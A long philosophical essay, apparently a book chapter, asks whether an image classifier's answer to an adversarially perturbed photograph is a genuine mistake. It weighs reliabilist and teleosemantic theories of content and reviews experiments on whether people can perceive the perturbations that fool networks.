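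Networks can make strange errors without an attacker, and researchers have collected unaltered ImageNet photographs that networks get badly wrong. Not every adversarial example is strange, because the new answer may be close to the right one. The change to the dog picture is subtle, but "cat" is a less radical error than "aeroplane" because a cat is also a furry pet. Radical errors may be impossible in a task with only two possible answers, but there is plenty of room for them when a medical system can choose among hundreds of neurological diseases. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine such a system diagnosing a brain tumour as meningitis because of an inscrutable pattern in a scan.

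Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue against the idea that we can judge how far to trust a network by its error rate. Suppose a cancer specialist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, seems to imply that we should believe the AI. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply with an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger is nearly always right about which photographs show cubes, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After such an answer, we would doubt that he knew what he was talking about, even if his score remained excellent.

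This problem rarely arises with people, because we have a lifetime's knowledge of the mistakes they make from making the same ones ourselves. When we rely on a doctor's record, we also rely on that knowledge. We do not have it for networks, so the same error rate gives us less reason to trust a network.

Weighting errors by harm could give a better comparison than counting them, but only if we know roughly what the rare errors will be like. If the specialist's 50 errors each do one unit of harm, they do 50 in total. If eight of the AI's ten errors do one unit each and the other two do 50 each, the total is 108, and the weighted score would favour the specialist. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody can know in advance even roughly what strange errors will be like, because people cannot see what triggers them and the network does not order the possible answers by similarity as people do.

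*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) argues that Humphreys asks too much if a single serious error is enough to end our trust. A face-recognition program that fails when people wear masks may still be reliable for uncovered faces, so we should suspend our trust where masks are common and keep it elsewhere. By the same reasoning, we could trust the network with ordinary photographs but not with those an attacker may have altered. This works only if we can tell which situation we are in, and perturbations are harder to spot than masks.

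Durán also suggests running a program again after a serious error. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic rather than bad luck. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so its mistake on the altered dog image would count as systematic, however rare such images are.

### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys proposed amending reliabilism by limiting how strange a model's errors may be. Researchers would turn people's judgements of similarity into a measure of distance between answers, then choose a threshold δ. They would count a model as reliable only if its answer is within δ of the correct one for every input. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a practical version, in which people may use a model only if it meets this condition.

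For example, suppose people's judgements put "dog" at a distance of 1 from "wolf", 2 from "cat" and 9 from "aeroplane". With a threshold of 5, the answer "cat" for the altered dog image would be acceptable. But an attacker who can choose the target could probably have made the network answer "aeroplane", which would not be acceptable.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two difficulties with the condition. The condition covers every possible input, and researchers can test only some of them, so nobody can be certain that a model meets it. Researchers could check only that no error so far had exceeded the threshold, which is much like the testing they already do. The condition might also rule out an accurate model that makes strange errors in favour of a less accurate one that doesn't make them. This would be hard to defend where accuracy matters more to patients than avoiding strange errors.

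The mathematical proof about digits only partly addresses the first difficulty. It covered infinitely many altered images, but only ones close to particular test digits. It also guaranteed that the answer would stay the same, whereas the condition requires an answer close to the truth. The second difficulty is realistic. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4.5 points, although nobody measured whether the remaining errors were less strange.

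*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) describes one way to compare the errors of machines and people. It takes the images both get wrong and measures how often they give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. If they agree on 40 per cent of these images and chance would produce 20 per cent, the score is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.25. This measure would leave out the altered photograph of the dog, because people get it right.

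### Good evidence and a wrong answer

Suppose a careful witness testifies that a signature is genuine. She has compared the slant, the pressure and the joins between letters with dozens of real examples, and these signs have rarely misled her before. This time a skilled forger has reproduced them. Her testimony is false, even though she used good evidence in her usual way. It is consistent to say both that she is competent and that she got it wrong.

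The same is true of the network if the perturbation contains a pattern that predicts "cat" in ordinary photographs. The network can use predictive evidence and still be wrong, because the first describes how it reached its answer and the second compares that answer with the dog. The comparison with the witness is somewhat generous to the network, because the forger left nothing for her to notice, whereas the dog's ears and muzzle are still visible in the photograph. A closer comparison would be a witness who carelessly accepted a signature with the wrong name because the pen pressure was right.

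## Mistakes judged by what the network represents

The witness was wrong because she testified that the signature was genuine. If she had testified only that it had the usual slant and pressure, she would have been right even if it was forged. Whether the network is wrong likewise depends on what its answer means. People read "cat" as a description of the animal in the photograph, and by that standard the answer is false. If some state inside the network represents something, the network can also be judged by what that state represents, which does not depend on how people read the output.

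### Why error needs content

A state's *content* is what it represents, and therefore what has to be the case for the state to be correct. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever contrast the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with a sock, which cannot be true or false because it does not represent anything. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the actual situation. On a cold, bright day, the belief that it is sunny is true and the belief that it is hot is false, and the two beliefs differ only in their content.

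The "cat" state is whatever activity inside the network makes "cat" its top answer. The altered photograph leads to a misrepresentation only if this state's content excludes the dog. One obvious idea is that the state's causes determine its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) begins with a crude version, by which a state represents cats if and only if a cat always causes it.

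This theory makes mistakes impossible. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. A fox has now caused her mental state, so cats are not its only cause, and it cannot represent cats. The best remaining candidate is "cat or small fox", which makes Joan's thought true. Every apparent mistake adds another item to what the state represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such descriptions.

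If the "cat" state meant whatever causes it, the network could never be wrong, so this theory would offer no special defence of its answers to altered dogs. If altered dogs also cause the state, it would mean "cat or altered dog". The answer would then be true, and it would follow that the output is no malfunction, which is the third step of the four-step argument. But the same would follow for every other answer. If the network labelled a sofa "cat", the state would mean "cat, altered dog or sofa".

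We could repair the theory by counting only what causes the state under good conditions, such as when nobody has tampered with the photograph. That excludes altered photographs of dogs but not ordinary mistakes, and the normally trained network of Ilyas and colleagues mislabelled 4.7 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. If we instead defined good conditions more narrowly, as those in which only cats cause the state, we would have decided what the state represents before applying the theory.

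### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories appeal to functions instead, and explain misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because natural selection preserved pineal glands for the way secreting it helped their owners. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating cats and sometimes fail to do so.

Networks do not evolve, but most of these theories allow functions to arise from learning too. Training differs from natural selection in that an algorithm calculates how to change the weights, whereas natural selection works on competing variants. But training keeps the changes that lower the error, and the philosopher Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction, when some things are kept and others are not. Nicholas Shea's theory also allows designers to give a system its functions.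 So it is reasonable to ask what training selected the "cat" state for.

The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Such things are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the state that causes the snap represents flies or food, but right if it represents small, dark, moving things. Fodor asks us to suppose that all flies, and only flies, were small, dark and moving in the frog's surroundings. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have helped the frog's ancestors equally, so the history of selection could not determine which of them the state is for.

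Dretske, who holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, found a similar difficulty in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, which the bar magnet has changed. Similarly, if a network's function is to indicate patterns typical of cats, it makes no mistake when it responds to such a pattern that an attacker has added to a photograph.

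Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. There would then be no fixed list of nearby signs that the state could represent instead. A network learns new signs of cats during training, but none afterwards. By this test, its "cat" state might mean only that one or more of those signs are present. Dretske later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. It would have meant that a creature's innate senses could never misrepresent anything.

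### Whether training selected for cats or for the pattern

In the earlier example, the non-robust pattern occurred in 90 of 100 cats and ten of 100 dogs. A state that followed the pattern would be right about 180 of the 200 photographs, while one that followed the animals would be right about all of them. Training rewarded agreement with the labels, so it penalised the answer "cat" for the ten dogs with the pattern. This is a reason to think that training selected the state for indicating cats, at least if such exceptions were common enough to affect the weights. If the pattern had occurred in every cat and no dogs, the network would be in the same position as Fodor's frog.

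Strictly speaking, training selected for agreement with the label "cat", since it also rewarded the answer "cat" for any dogs that annotators had mislabelled as cats. This doesn't matter for the altered dog, because annotators would label it "dog".

Exceptions do not remove every difficulty, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Karen Neander's example of antelope with an altered form of haemoglobin. It increased their oxygen uptake, which let them graze on higher ground with richer pasture, and so improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Natural selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects, so it seems arbitrary to call one of them its function. Similarly, training kept certain weights because they made the "cat" state respond to the pattern, and because this response brought the network's answers closer to the labels. An explanation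 of why the network has those weights must mention both the pattern and the cats. Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about which of these the state's content should include.

### What the system responds to and what its users need

In Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what evolution selected the system to respond to, and evolution cannot select a sensitivity that the system never had. A frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog is therefore right about the pellet. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when those with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

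The network does not respond to an animal's ancestry either, only to what appears in photographs, but its state need not represent pixels. A frog's visual system responds both to an object and to the light reflected from it, so Neander also has to explain why the frog's state represents the object rather than the light. She answers that evolution selected the response to light because it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

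If we extend this idea to classifiers, whether and why the answer is wrong depends on where the pattern comes from. If it comes from the way cats' fur reflects light, responding to the pixels was a means of responding to the fur. The state then represents fur of that kind, and the answer is wrong because the dog does not have it. If the pattern comes from how people save pictures of cats, the state represents something about how the file was made. The answer is then wrong because this file was not made that way, not because the animal is a dog. The state would represent the pattern in the pixels only if the pattern had no such source, and in that case the answer would be right. Nobody has traced the patterns in enough detail to decide between these possibilities, so Neander's theory does not yet give a definite verdict.

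Ruth Millikan looks instead at what uses a state, which she calls its consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger at that time and place, so the slap represents danger there and then, even when it is a false alarm. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents food, so the frog is wrong about the pellet.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski illustrates the disagreement with a story about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation allows some of them to detect red, which they enjoy seeing, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this habit keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state that red produces in the kimu represents a place free of snorf, while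 Neander's implies that it represents red. Pietroski favours red, and points out that the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf.

The red flag is much like a perturbation, because someone has put a sign where the condition that made it useful does not hold. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, which makes them wrong about the flag. She replies that a state need not represent the property that causes it.

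To apply Millikan's theory to the network, we need to know who or what uses its answers. The rescue organisation can safely skip photographs labelled "cat" only if they do not show dogs, so the answer is an error for its purpose. The same state would be correct for the website that keeps any picture of an animal. Both could use the same network, so what the state represents seems to depend on who is using it. A defender of the theory could reply that the only uses that count are those that helped to shape the network. The only process that used the network's answers during training was the error calculation, which depended on whether they agreed with the labels. The answer is an error by that standard, whoever uses the network later.

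### Always wrong in the same way

Theories that derive content from past success have trouble with states that are never correct. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, calls a state a *reliable misrepresentation* if it regularly ascribes a property to things in the same circumstances and is always wrong to do so. For example, if nothing is really coloured, as some philosophers believe, our experience of red would always be false, even though ripe tomatoes regularly cause it and it is useful to us.

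One altered photograph does not make the "cat" state a reliable misrepresentation, because the network's other "cat" answers are mostly true. But attackers could alter every photograph of a dog or cat, as in the last row of the earlier table of patterns, so that the network labels every dog "cat" and every cat "dog". If the state's content comes from the original training, every "cat" answer would then be false, and the state would be a reliable misrepresentation.

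Teleosemantics can allow for this, but Mendelovici argues that such cases are unstable. A state that reliably occurs with something tends to be useful, and selection will eventually preserve it for that connection. If engineers started keeping versions of the network because "cat" now reliably indicated a dog, "cat" would come to represent dogs, and the network's answers would become true. As long as nobody retrains or replaces the network, "cat" can keep its content and the answers can stay false.

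Mendelovici concludes that teleosemantics wrongly rules out what she calls clean cases, which are useful and remain stable over generations. One example is colour experience if nothing is coloured. Marc Artiga, who defends teleosemantics, agrees that it rules out these cases but does not think this is a problem. The dispute matters for the altered dog mainly because it shows that useful answers need not be true. Even if engineers find the pattern useful, the network may be representing cats incorrectly rather than the pattern correctly.

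### Content that comes from labels

Cappelen and Dever discuss adversarial examples while criticising a rival view, which treats a network's output only as evidence and gives it no content. Their example is a network that makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. They point out that a perturbation causes *misclassification* only if the network was a stop-sign detector. If we don't mention content, we can say only that the network detects some complicated structural property of photographs, and that the perturbation has separated this property from stop signs. They raise this as a difficulty for the rival view, not as their own verdict on adversarial examples.

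They also argue that training gives no good reason to expect the structural property to accompany stop signs in new photographs. This is too strong, at least for photographs from the same source, because the shifted-label experiment suggests that non-robust patterns help networks classify them. But the point about the word "misclassification" still holds, because a property can reliably indicate a stop sign without being what the network represents.

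Cappelen and Dever base their own account on Saul Kripke's theory of names. Richard Feynman's parents named him, other people picked up the name, and eventually someone who knows hardly anything about him can use it to refer to him. The name refers to Feynman because of this history, not because of anything in the speaker's head. For a network, the labelled training examples play the role of the parents' naming. In the book's example, an imaginary bank uses a program called SmartCredit to rate borrowers. Its output means "high risk" because people labelled earlier borrowers as high or low risk, and training rewarded the program for agreeing with them. By the same reasoning, the answer "cat" is about cats, so it is wrong for the altered image of a dog, whatever pattern led to it.

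A version of the disjunction problem returns when the labels contain mistakes. Suppose a programmer mislabels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as "high risk". The output means "high risk or one of A, B and C" if its meaning is whatever the examples with that label have in common, but it means "high risk" if its meaning is what the programmer had in mind.

The measure of error may also affect what a program represents. Suppose a program gives a probability of only 0.01 to "high risk" for a borrower who really is high risk. Lowering that probability to 0.001 would raise the logarithmic measure that engineers often use by 50 per cent, but it would raise the Brier score, which uses squared differences, by less than 2 per cent. Two programs that learn from the same labels with different measures may therefore tolerate different mistakes, and Cappelen and Dever think they might represent different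 properties.

Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the reading of the output that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. In ordinary use, we usually learn something about an animal if we take "cat" to mean cat, but only about pixels if we take it to mean the pattern. Where attackers are common, taking it to mean cat will often leave us with false beliefs, and we might gain more knowledge by taking it to mean the pattern. The same network's output could then mean different things in different places. Cappelen and Dever are open to this kind of result, since they allow the bank's environment and lending policy to affect what SmartCredit's output means. But it makes what counts as a mistake by the network depend heavily on people's labels and interests.

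### How a system would correct itself

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that theories that use a state's past to determine what it represents face a dilemma. If a state represents only what it perfectly indicated during learning, it can have a definite content, but a creature could not misrepresent anything while it was still learning. If a weaker connection is enough, such mistakes become possible, but the state will be weakly connected to many things, so its content will not be definite. Buckner cites Dretske's remark that without a determinate function we can "always exonerate" a system of error by changing our view of what it should indicate.

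He looks instead at how systems that learn by predicting what they will sense next would correct themselves. A creature that takes a plastic decoy for a duck might expect it to quack. When it doesn't, the creature has evidence of a mistake and can change which signs it relies on, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking. The content of a state is the property that the state is likely to indicate better, in the creature's environment, if such corrections change it. The creature does not need to know that property in advance, because each correction depends only on comparing a prediction with what it senses next.

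This allows for mistakes during learning. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell tigers from cats, so her past abilities do not show that she was wrong. But Buckner thinks her concept was already a concept of cats, because she would learn to tell them apart.

A frog that keeps snapping at pellets no matter how much evidence it gets that they are not flies has no content of this kind. Buckner sums this up as "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". The frog's state may still have simpler kinds of content from evolution or conditioning, so his theory need not replace teleosemantics for such creatures.

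A classifier with frozen weights is like the frog because it will give the same answer for the altered dog image every time, whatever happens afterwards. By Buckner's theory, then, its "cat" state seems to have no forward-looking content, so the answer cannot be a mistake about such content.

Engineers could resume training, but that would not clearly help. Buckner sets aside learning from labels, because the person who provides the right answers is then supplying what a theory of content should explain. The result would also depend on the engineers' choices, not on what the network would do if left to itself. With more training on ordinary photographs, the network would probably keep relying on the pattern, while with adversarial training it would rely on the pattern less.

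A system that kept learning from its own predictions would be different. Suppose someone tampers with a household robot's camera so that the pattern appears over a dog. The robot takes the dog for a cat and expects it to meow, but the dog barks. If such surprises lead the robot to rely less on the pattern and more on better signs of cats, its state was about cats all along, and taking the dog for a cat was a mistake the robot could discover for itself.

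### Whether mathematical content is enough

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that explanations in cognitive science do not strictly need *cognitive* content, which concerns things in the world, such as cats. She distinguishes it from *mathematical* content, the inputs and outputs of the function that a system computes. In her view, only mathematical content is really in the system, and talk of cats is a convenient gloss that helps people understand what the computation is good for. If we identify the network's function by its weights, the network computes the right output for the altered photograph, so we can find no mathematical error.

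Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, uses adversarial examples to argue against this view. Mathematical contents can explain failures only if the contents and the failures are systematically related. When someone's hand overshoots a cup, for example, the brain may have calculated too large a movement, and the larger the calculated movement, the further the hand overshoots. Adversarial examples do not seem to fit this model, because they often cause the same error in networks with different weights and designs, and therefore different mathematical contents. Facchin adds that explanations of adversarial examples, including that of Ilyas and colleagues, bring in cognitive content, so this content must be more than a gloss.

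The argument from transfer is not decisive, because Egan could reply, like Goodfellow and colleagues, that networks with different weights compute similar functions. Ilyas and colleagues probably do not need cognitive content either, since a function of the image can correlate with a label without anything inside the network representing a cat. Facchin's case is stronger if we want to explain why the answer is a mistake, because we can use a function from pixels to labels to predict the network's answer but not to determine whether it is correct.

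Facchin also argues that mathematical content is indeterminate. A device might output the symbol @ if both its inputs are @, and # otherwise. If @ stands for "true" and # for "false", the device computes "and". If we swap the meanings, the same device computes "or". Building it into a larger machine does not settle which it computes, because we can swap the meanings throughout that machine as well. The same question arises for a classifier's outputs. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the fourth score stands for "cat" because people put that name fourth on the list, and nothing in the arithmetic connects it with cats.

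### Looking for content inside a network

Recent research on what networks represent faces the same problem. Researchers have found that as networks grow, their internal states become more similarly organised, even when the networks have different designs or one processes text and another images. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", this happens because the networks are all approaching the structure of a single underlying reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that the measurements compare only which inputs each network treats as similar. Two networks could match in this respect without our knowing what any of their states represent, or which of their states are errors.

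They also cite a mathematical argument that accidental correlations are more likely in larger networks. After researchers corrected for this, many of the similarities disappeared, but some more local ones remained.

The objection also applies to adversarial examples that fool many networks. Such transfer may show that the networks respond to the same pattern, but it does not show whether their states represent the pattern or cats. Landau and Keren recommend studying how a state contributes to success or failure in a task and which later parts of the network use it. This is close to Millikan's approach, which would treat those later parts as the state's consumers.

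Misrepresentation also complicates the search for meaningful units inside a network. Suppose researchers look for a unit that is active when, and only when, a photograph shows a cat. A unit that represents cats but is sometimes wrong would fail this test. If it were also active for certain dogs, correlations alone could not show whether it represented both cats and those dogs, or represented only cats and was sometimes wrong.

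Training lowers the error of the whole network, not of each unit separately, so asking what training shaped a unit to do may not settle what the unit represents. A unit that responds to both cats and car wheels can be as useful as a unit for cats alone if another unit responds only to wheels and a later layer subtracts that second unit's activity. The network's final answer may therefore have a definite content even if no single unit does.

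Examining the weights might not settle the matter in any case. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. Most teleosemantic theories imply that the copy's brain states have no content at first, because they have no history of selection. Likewise, if a random number generator happened to produce a trained classifier's weights, the resulting network would also answer "cat" for the altered dog, but under these theories the answer would not be a misrepresentation. Landau and Keren point out that, in Shea's theory, Davidson's copy could acquire content once it began to learn from feedback. A network with frozen weights could not acquire it that way.

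The next table gives verdicts on the altered photograph. Its last column covers bug-type adversarial examples, where the answer is an error even if the state represents only the pattern, because the pattern is absent.

| What the "cat" state represents | Theory that favours this | An error if the perturbation adds the pattern? | An error if it is bug-type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Millikan's, if users need to tell cats from dogs; Cappelen and Dever's, if the labels fix the content | Yes | Yes |
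| The kind of fur that produces the pattern | Neander's, if the pattern comes from the animal | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern in the pixels | Neander's, if the pattern has no further source | No | Yes |
| Cat or altered dog | The crude causal theory | No | No |
| Nothing, in the forward-looking sense | Buckner's, if the weights are frozen | Neither right nor wrong | Neither right nor wrong |

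## Whether people can perceive what the network responds to

Whatever the "cat" state represents, something in the pixels of the altered photograph brings it about, and people may or may not be able to perceive that something. Researchers have tested this, with conclusions that seem to conflict. Some found that people can decipher adversarial images, some that they largely cannot, and some that the images sway people too. Much of the conflict disappears if we separate four things that a person who looks at the altered dog might do:

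- *Guess the label.* If told that a machine gave a surprising answer, the person picks "cat" over other wrong answers more often than chance would predict.
- *Be biased.* The person's own judgement shifts towards "cat", perhaps without their knowing it.
- *Notice the perturbation.* The person can tell that someone has altered the photograph.
- *Identify the feature.* The person can say what in the perturbation changed the network's answer.

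None of these guarantees the others. Someone might guess "cat" just from seeing the dog, because a dog is more likely to be mistaken for a cat than for a sofa. Someone else might notice a faint graininess that has nothing to do with cats. Only people who can pick out the feature itself, or learn to, have what the opening discussion called human grasp.

Whether people notice a perturbation depends heavily on its size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether each of 50 images contained a perturbation. The instructions used a change of 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image, and a change of 1/255 to warn people that some perturbations are hard to spot. Researchers routinely attack networks at both sizes, so some standard perturbations are easier to see than others.

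### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported eight online experiments, most with 200 participants. They told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers" and asked them to guess its answer.

Four of the experiments used 48 "fooling images". An algorithm generates coloured patterns, without starting from a photograph, and modifies them until a network confidently labels them as familiar objects, such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". When people chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the other images, they picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most people also preferred the network's label to its second choice, for example "bagel" to "pretzel" for a round golden blob. The results changed little in one version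 where the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

The other experiments used images that looked like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of altered pixels near one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading surface texture. People did better than chance in all of these experiments, but they could see the alterations in every case. Up to 14 per cent of a digit's pixels had changed, and the corner patches sometimes looked like tiny pictures of the target.

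Zhou and Firestone did not test perturbations like the one in the running case, but they doubted that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even if forced to choose between two labels. They suggested that the limits of the eye might explain this better than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects, since some of these perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor.

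They also suggested why the networks' labels seem so odd. People distinguish between what something looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier can't express this difference because it has to choose a label from its list. The label "bagel" may therefore mean only that the pattern is more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. This can be true even when "bagel" gets a very high probability, because the probabilities for all the labels have to add up to one.

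This works well for nonsense images, where no label is right. It helps less with the altered dog, because "dog" is on the list and the picture both resembles a dog and appears to be one. To people, it neither resembles a cat nor appears to be one.

### How much people and networks agree

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance, which gives little information about how often each person agreed. With 48 labels to choose from, someone who matched the network on just two of 48 images was above chance. By this measure, about 45 per cent of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. The next table compares this measure with Dujmović and colleagues' calculation of the average share of images on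 which people chose the network's answer.

| Images | Options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling images, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
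| Television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a patch | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Objects with altered texture | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

When all 48 labels were available, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One of these, which the network labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

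Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial properties such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the fooling images, each with four possible labels. Half the participants saw the network's label beside three random ones and chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. The others saw it beside labels that also suited the picture's obvious properties. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although the network had picked it from 1,000 labels with more than 99 per cent confidence.

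People's agreement with the network also depended on which image they saw. The algorithm had produced five images for each label, and the researchers asked a separate group which of the five looked most and least like the labelled object. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the network more often than chance on the most lifelike images and less often than chance on the least lifelike, though the network was equally confident about both sets. The researchers also generated new static-like images for two networks. When people had to pick which of three showed a named object, they did no better than chance on any of them.

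The researchers picked some of these labels and images because they would be difficult, so the low figures are no more typical than the high ones. Still, if people had perceived whatever made the network answer "volcano", adding "table lamp" to the options should not have mattered so much. They seem to have perceived properties that many objects share, which is enough to guess a label from a short list but not to identify the feature the network used.

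The reanalysis also suggests that people cannot always find the patterns that many networks share. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels suited the image's obvious properties, people chose the networks' label less often than they would have by chance. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they were not answering at random.

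Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, objects that the images people can decipher are a selected subset of adversarial examples, those that still partly fit human ways of recognising things. Zhou and Firestone could not have known in advance which images people would be able to decipher, and did not select them on that basis. But they chose kinds of attack that leave visible patterns, so the objection is fair against anyone who extends their results to the altered dog.

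Dujmović and colleagues reject poor eyesight as the main explanation for the disagreement. They point out that one algorithm produced some images that people could read and others that they could not, and that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. Their argument is good for visible alterations, but it does not show that eyesight is irrelevant when each pixel intensity changes by only a few steps.

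### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

People who guess a machine's label may be reasoning about the machine rather than reporting what they see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations affect what people themselves see. They showed 38 people each perturbed photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white patterns. People then pressed one of two buttons to say what the photograph showed, such as "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

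The researchers made the perturbations with ten networks at once, because one that fools many networks is more likely to affect a new observer. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurred the images roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel intensity changed by 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

A change that large might cause errors just by spoiling the picture. The researchers controlled for this in two ways. In one condition, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and texture of the change the same, but the flipped perturbation altered the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images. In another condition, neither button gave the correct answer. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed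 towards "dog". Damage to the picture would make the aeroplane harder to recognise but would give people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat".

In this second condition, people chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of animals or vegetables. They also made more mistakes with the normal perturbations than with the upside-down ones. This was true of 22 of 35 people in the cat and dog sessions, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables.

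*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same numbers of participants and the same size of perturbation, probably using the same data. Errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control, which is a real but small bias. By comparison, the attacks succeeded against the two further networks 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

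Elsayed and colleagues say that the typical image did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. They suggest that a brief glimpse leaves the brain little time to use its many feedback connections, so it works more like a network whose signals pass in only one direction. But Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, and the roughly 50 participants still made 13.5 per cent errors with the normal perturbations and 8.9 per cent with the upside-down ones. They acknowledge that some of the difference may be because the normal perturbation hid important parts of the animal that the upside-down version left visible.

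### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of only 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, the first two of which are within the running example's limit of 4/255. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as people wanted, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. The visible subject was the same in both versions, so it could not favour either. If people had been asked to name the animal instead, the visible dog would have decided almost every answer and hidden any slight influence of the perturbation.

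They ran three experiments of this type, each with nearly 400 people:

- In one, both versions showed the animal or object named in the question. One perturbation raised the networks' score for it and the other lowered it. People chose the version with the higher score 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. However, one perturbation might simply have sharpened the picture and the other blurred it.
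- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. People chose the first 5 to 7 points more often than chance. A separate test found that this version also looked more distorted, although the researchers present evidence that people were not choosing on that basis.
- In the last, one version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked for the more cat-like version and others for the more truck-like one. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

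The last design, which asked people, for example, which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat, is the best control for image quality. If people had just chosen the more distorted picture, they would have chosen the same one whichever question they were answering, but their choices depended on the question.

With changes of only two steps, people in this last experiment chose the networks' favoured version in 52 per cent of trials, as we would expect if they recognised it in four trials out of 100 and guessed in the other 96. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it in 85.3 per cent of trials, which by the same calculation corresponds to recognising it in about 71 out of 100. Inattention may explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it.

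The effect is statistically reliable because so many people took part. If 1,000 people each had a 52 per cent chance of choosing the right version of a picture, and chose independently, the majority would be right about nine times in ten. The information reaches human vision, but a single person can hardly use it. Perceiving a feature therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

Veerabadran and colleagues found the bias with perturbations from two quite different kinds of network, a convolutional one and one that directly compares distant parts of an image. They conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Human vision differs from both kinds of network far more than the networks differ from each other, so even faint agreement with people is some evidence that the patterns are not just artefacts of networks.

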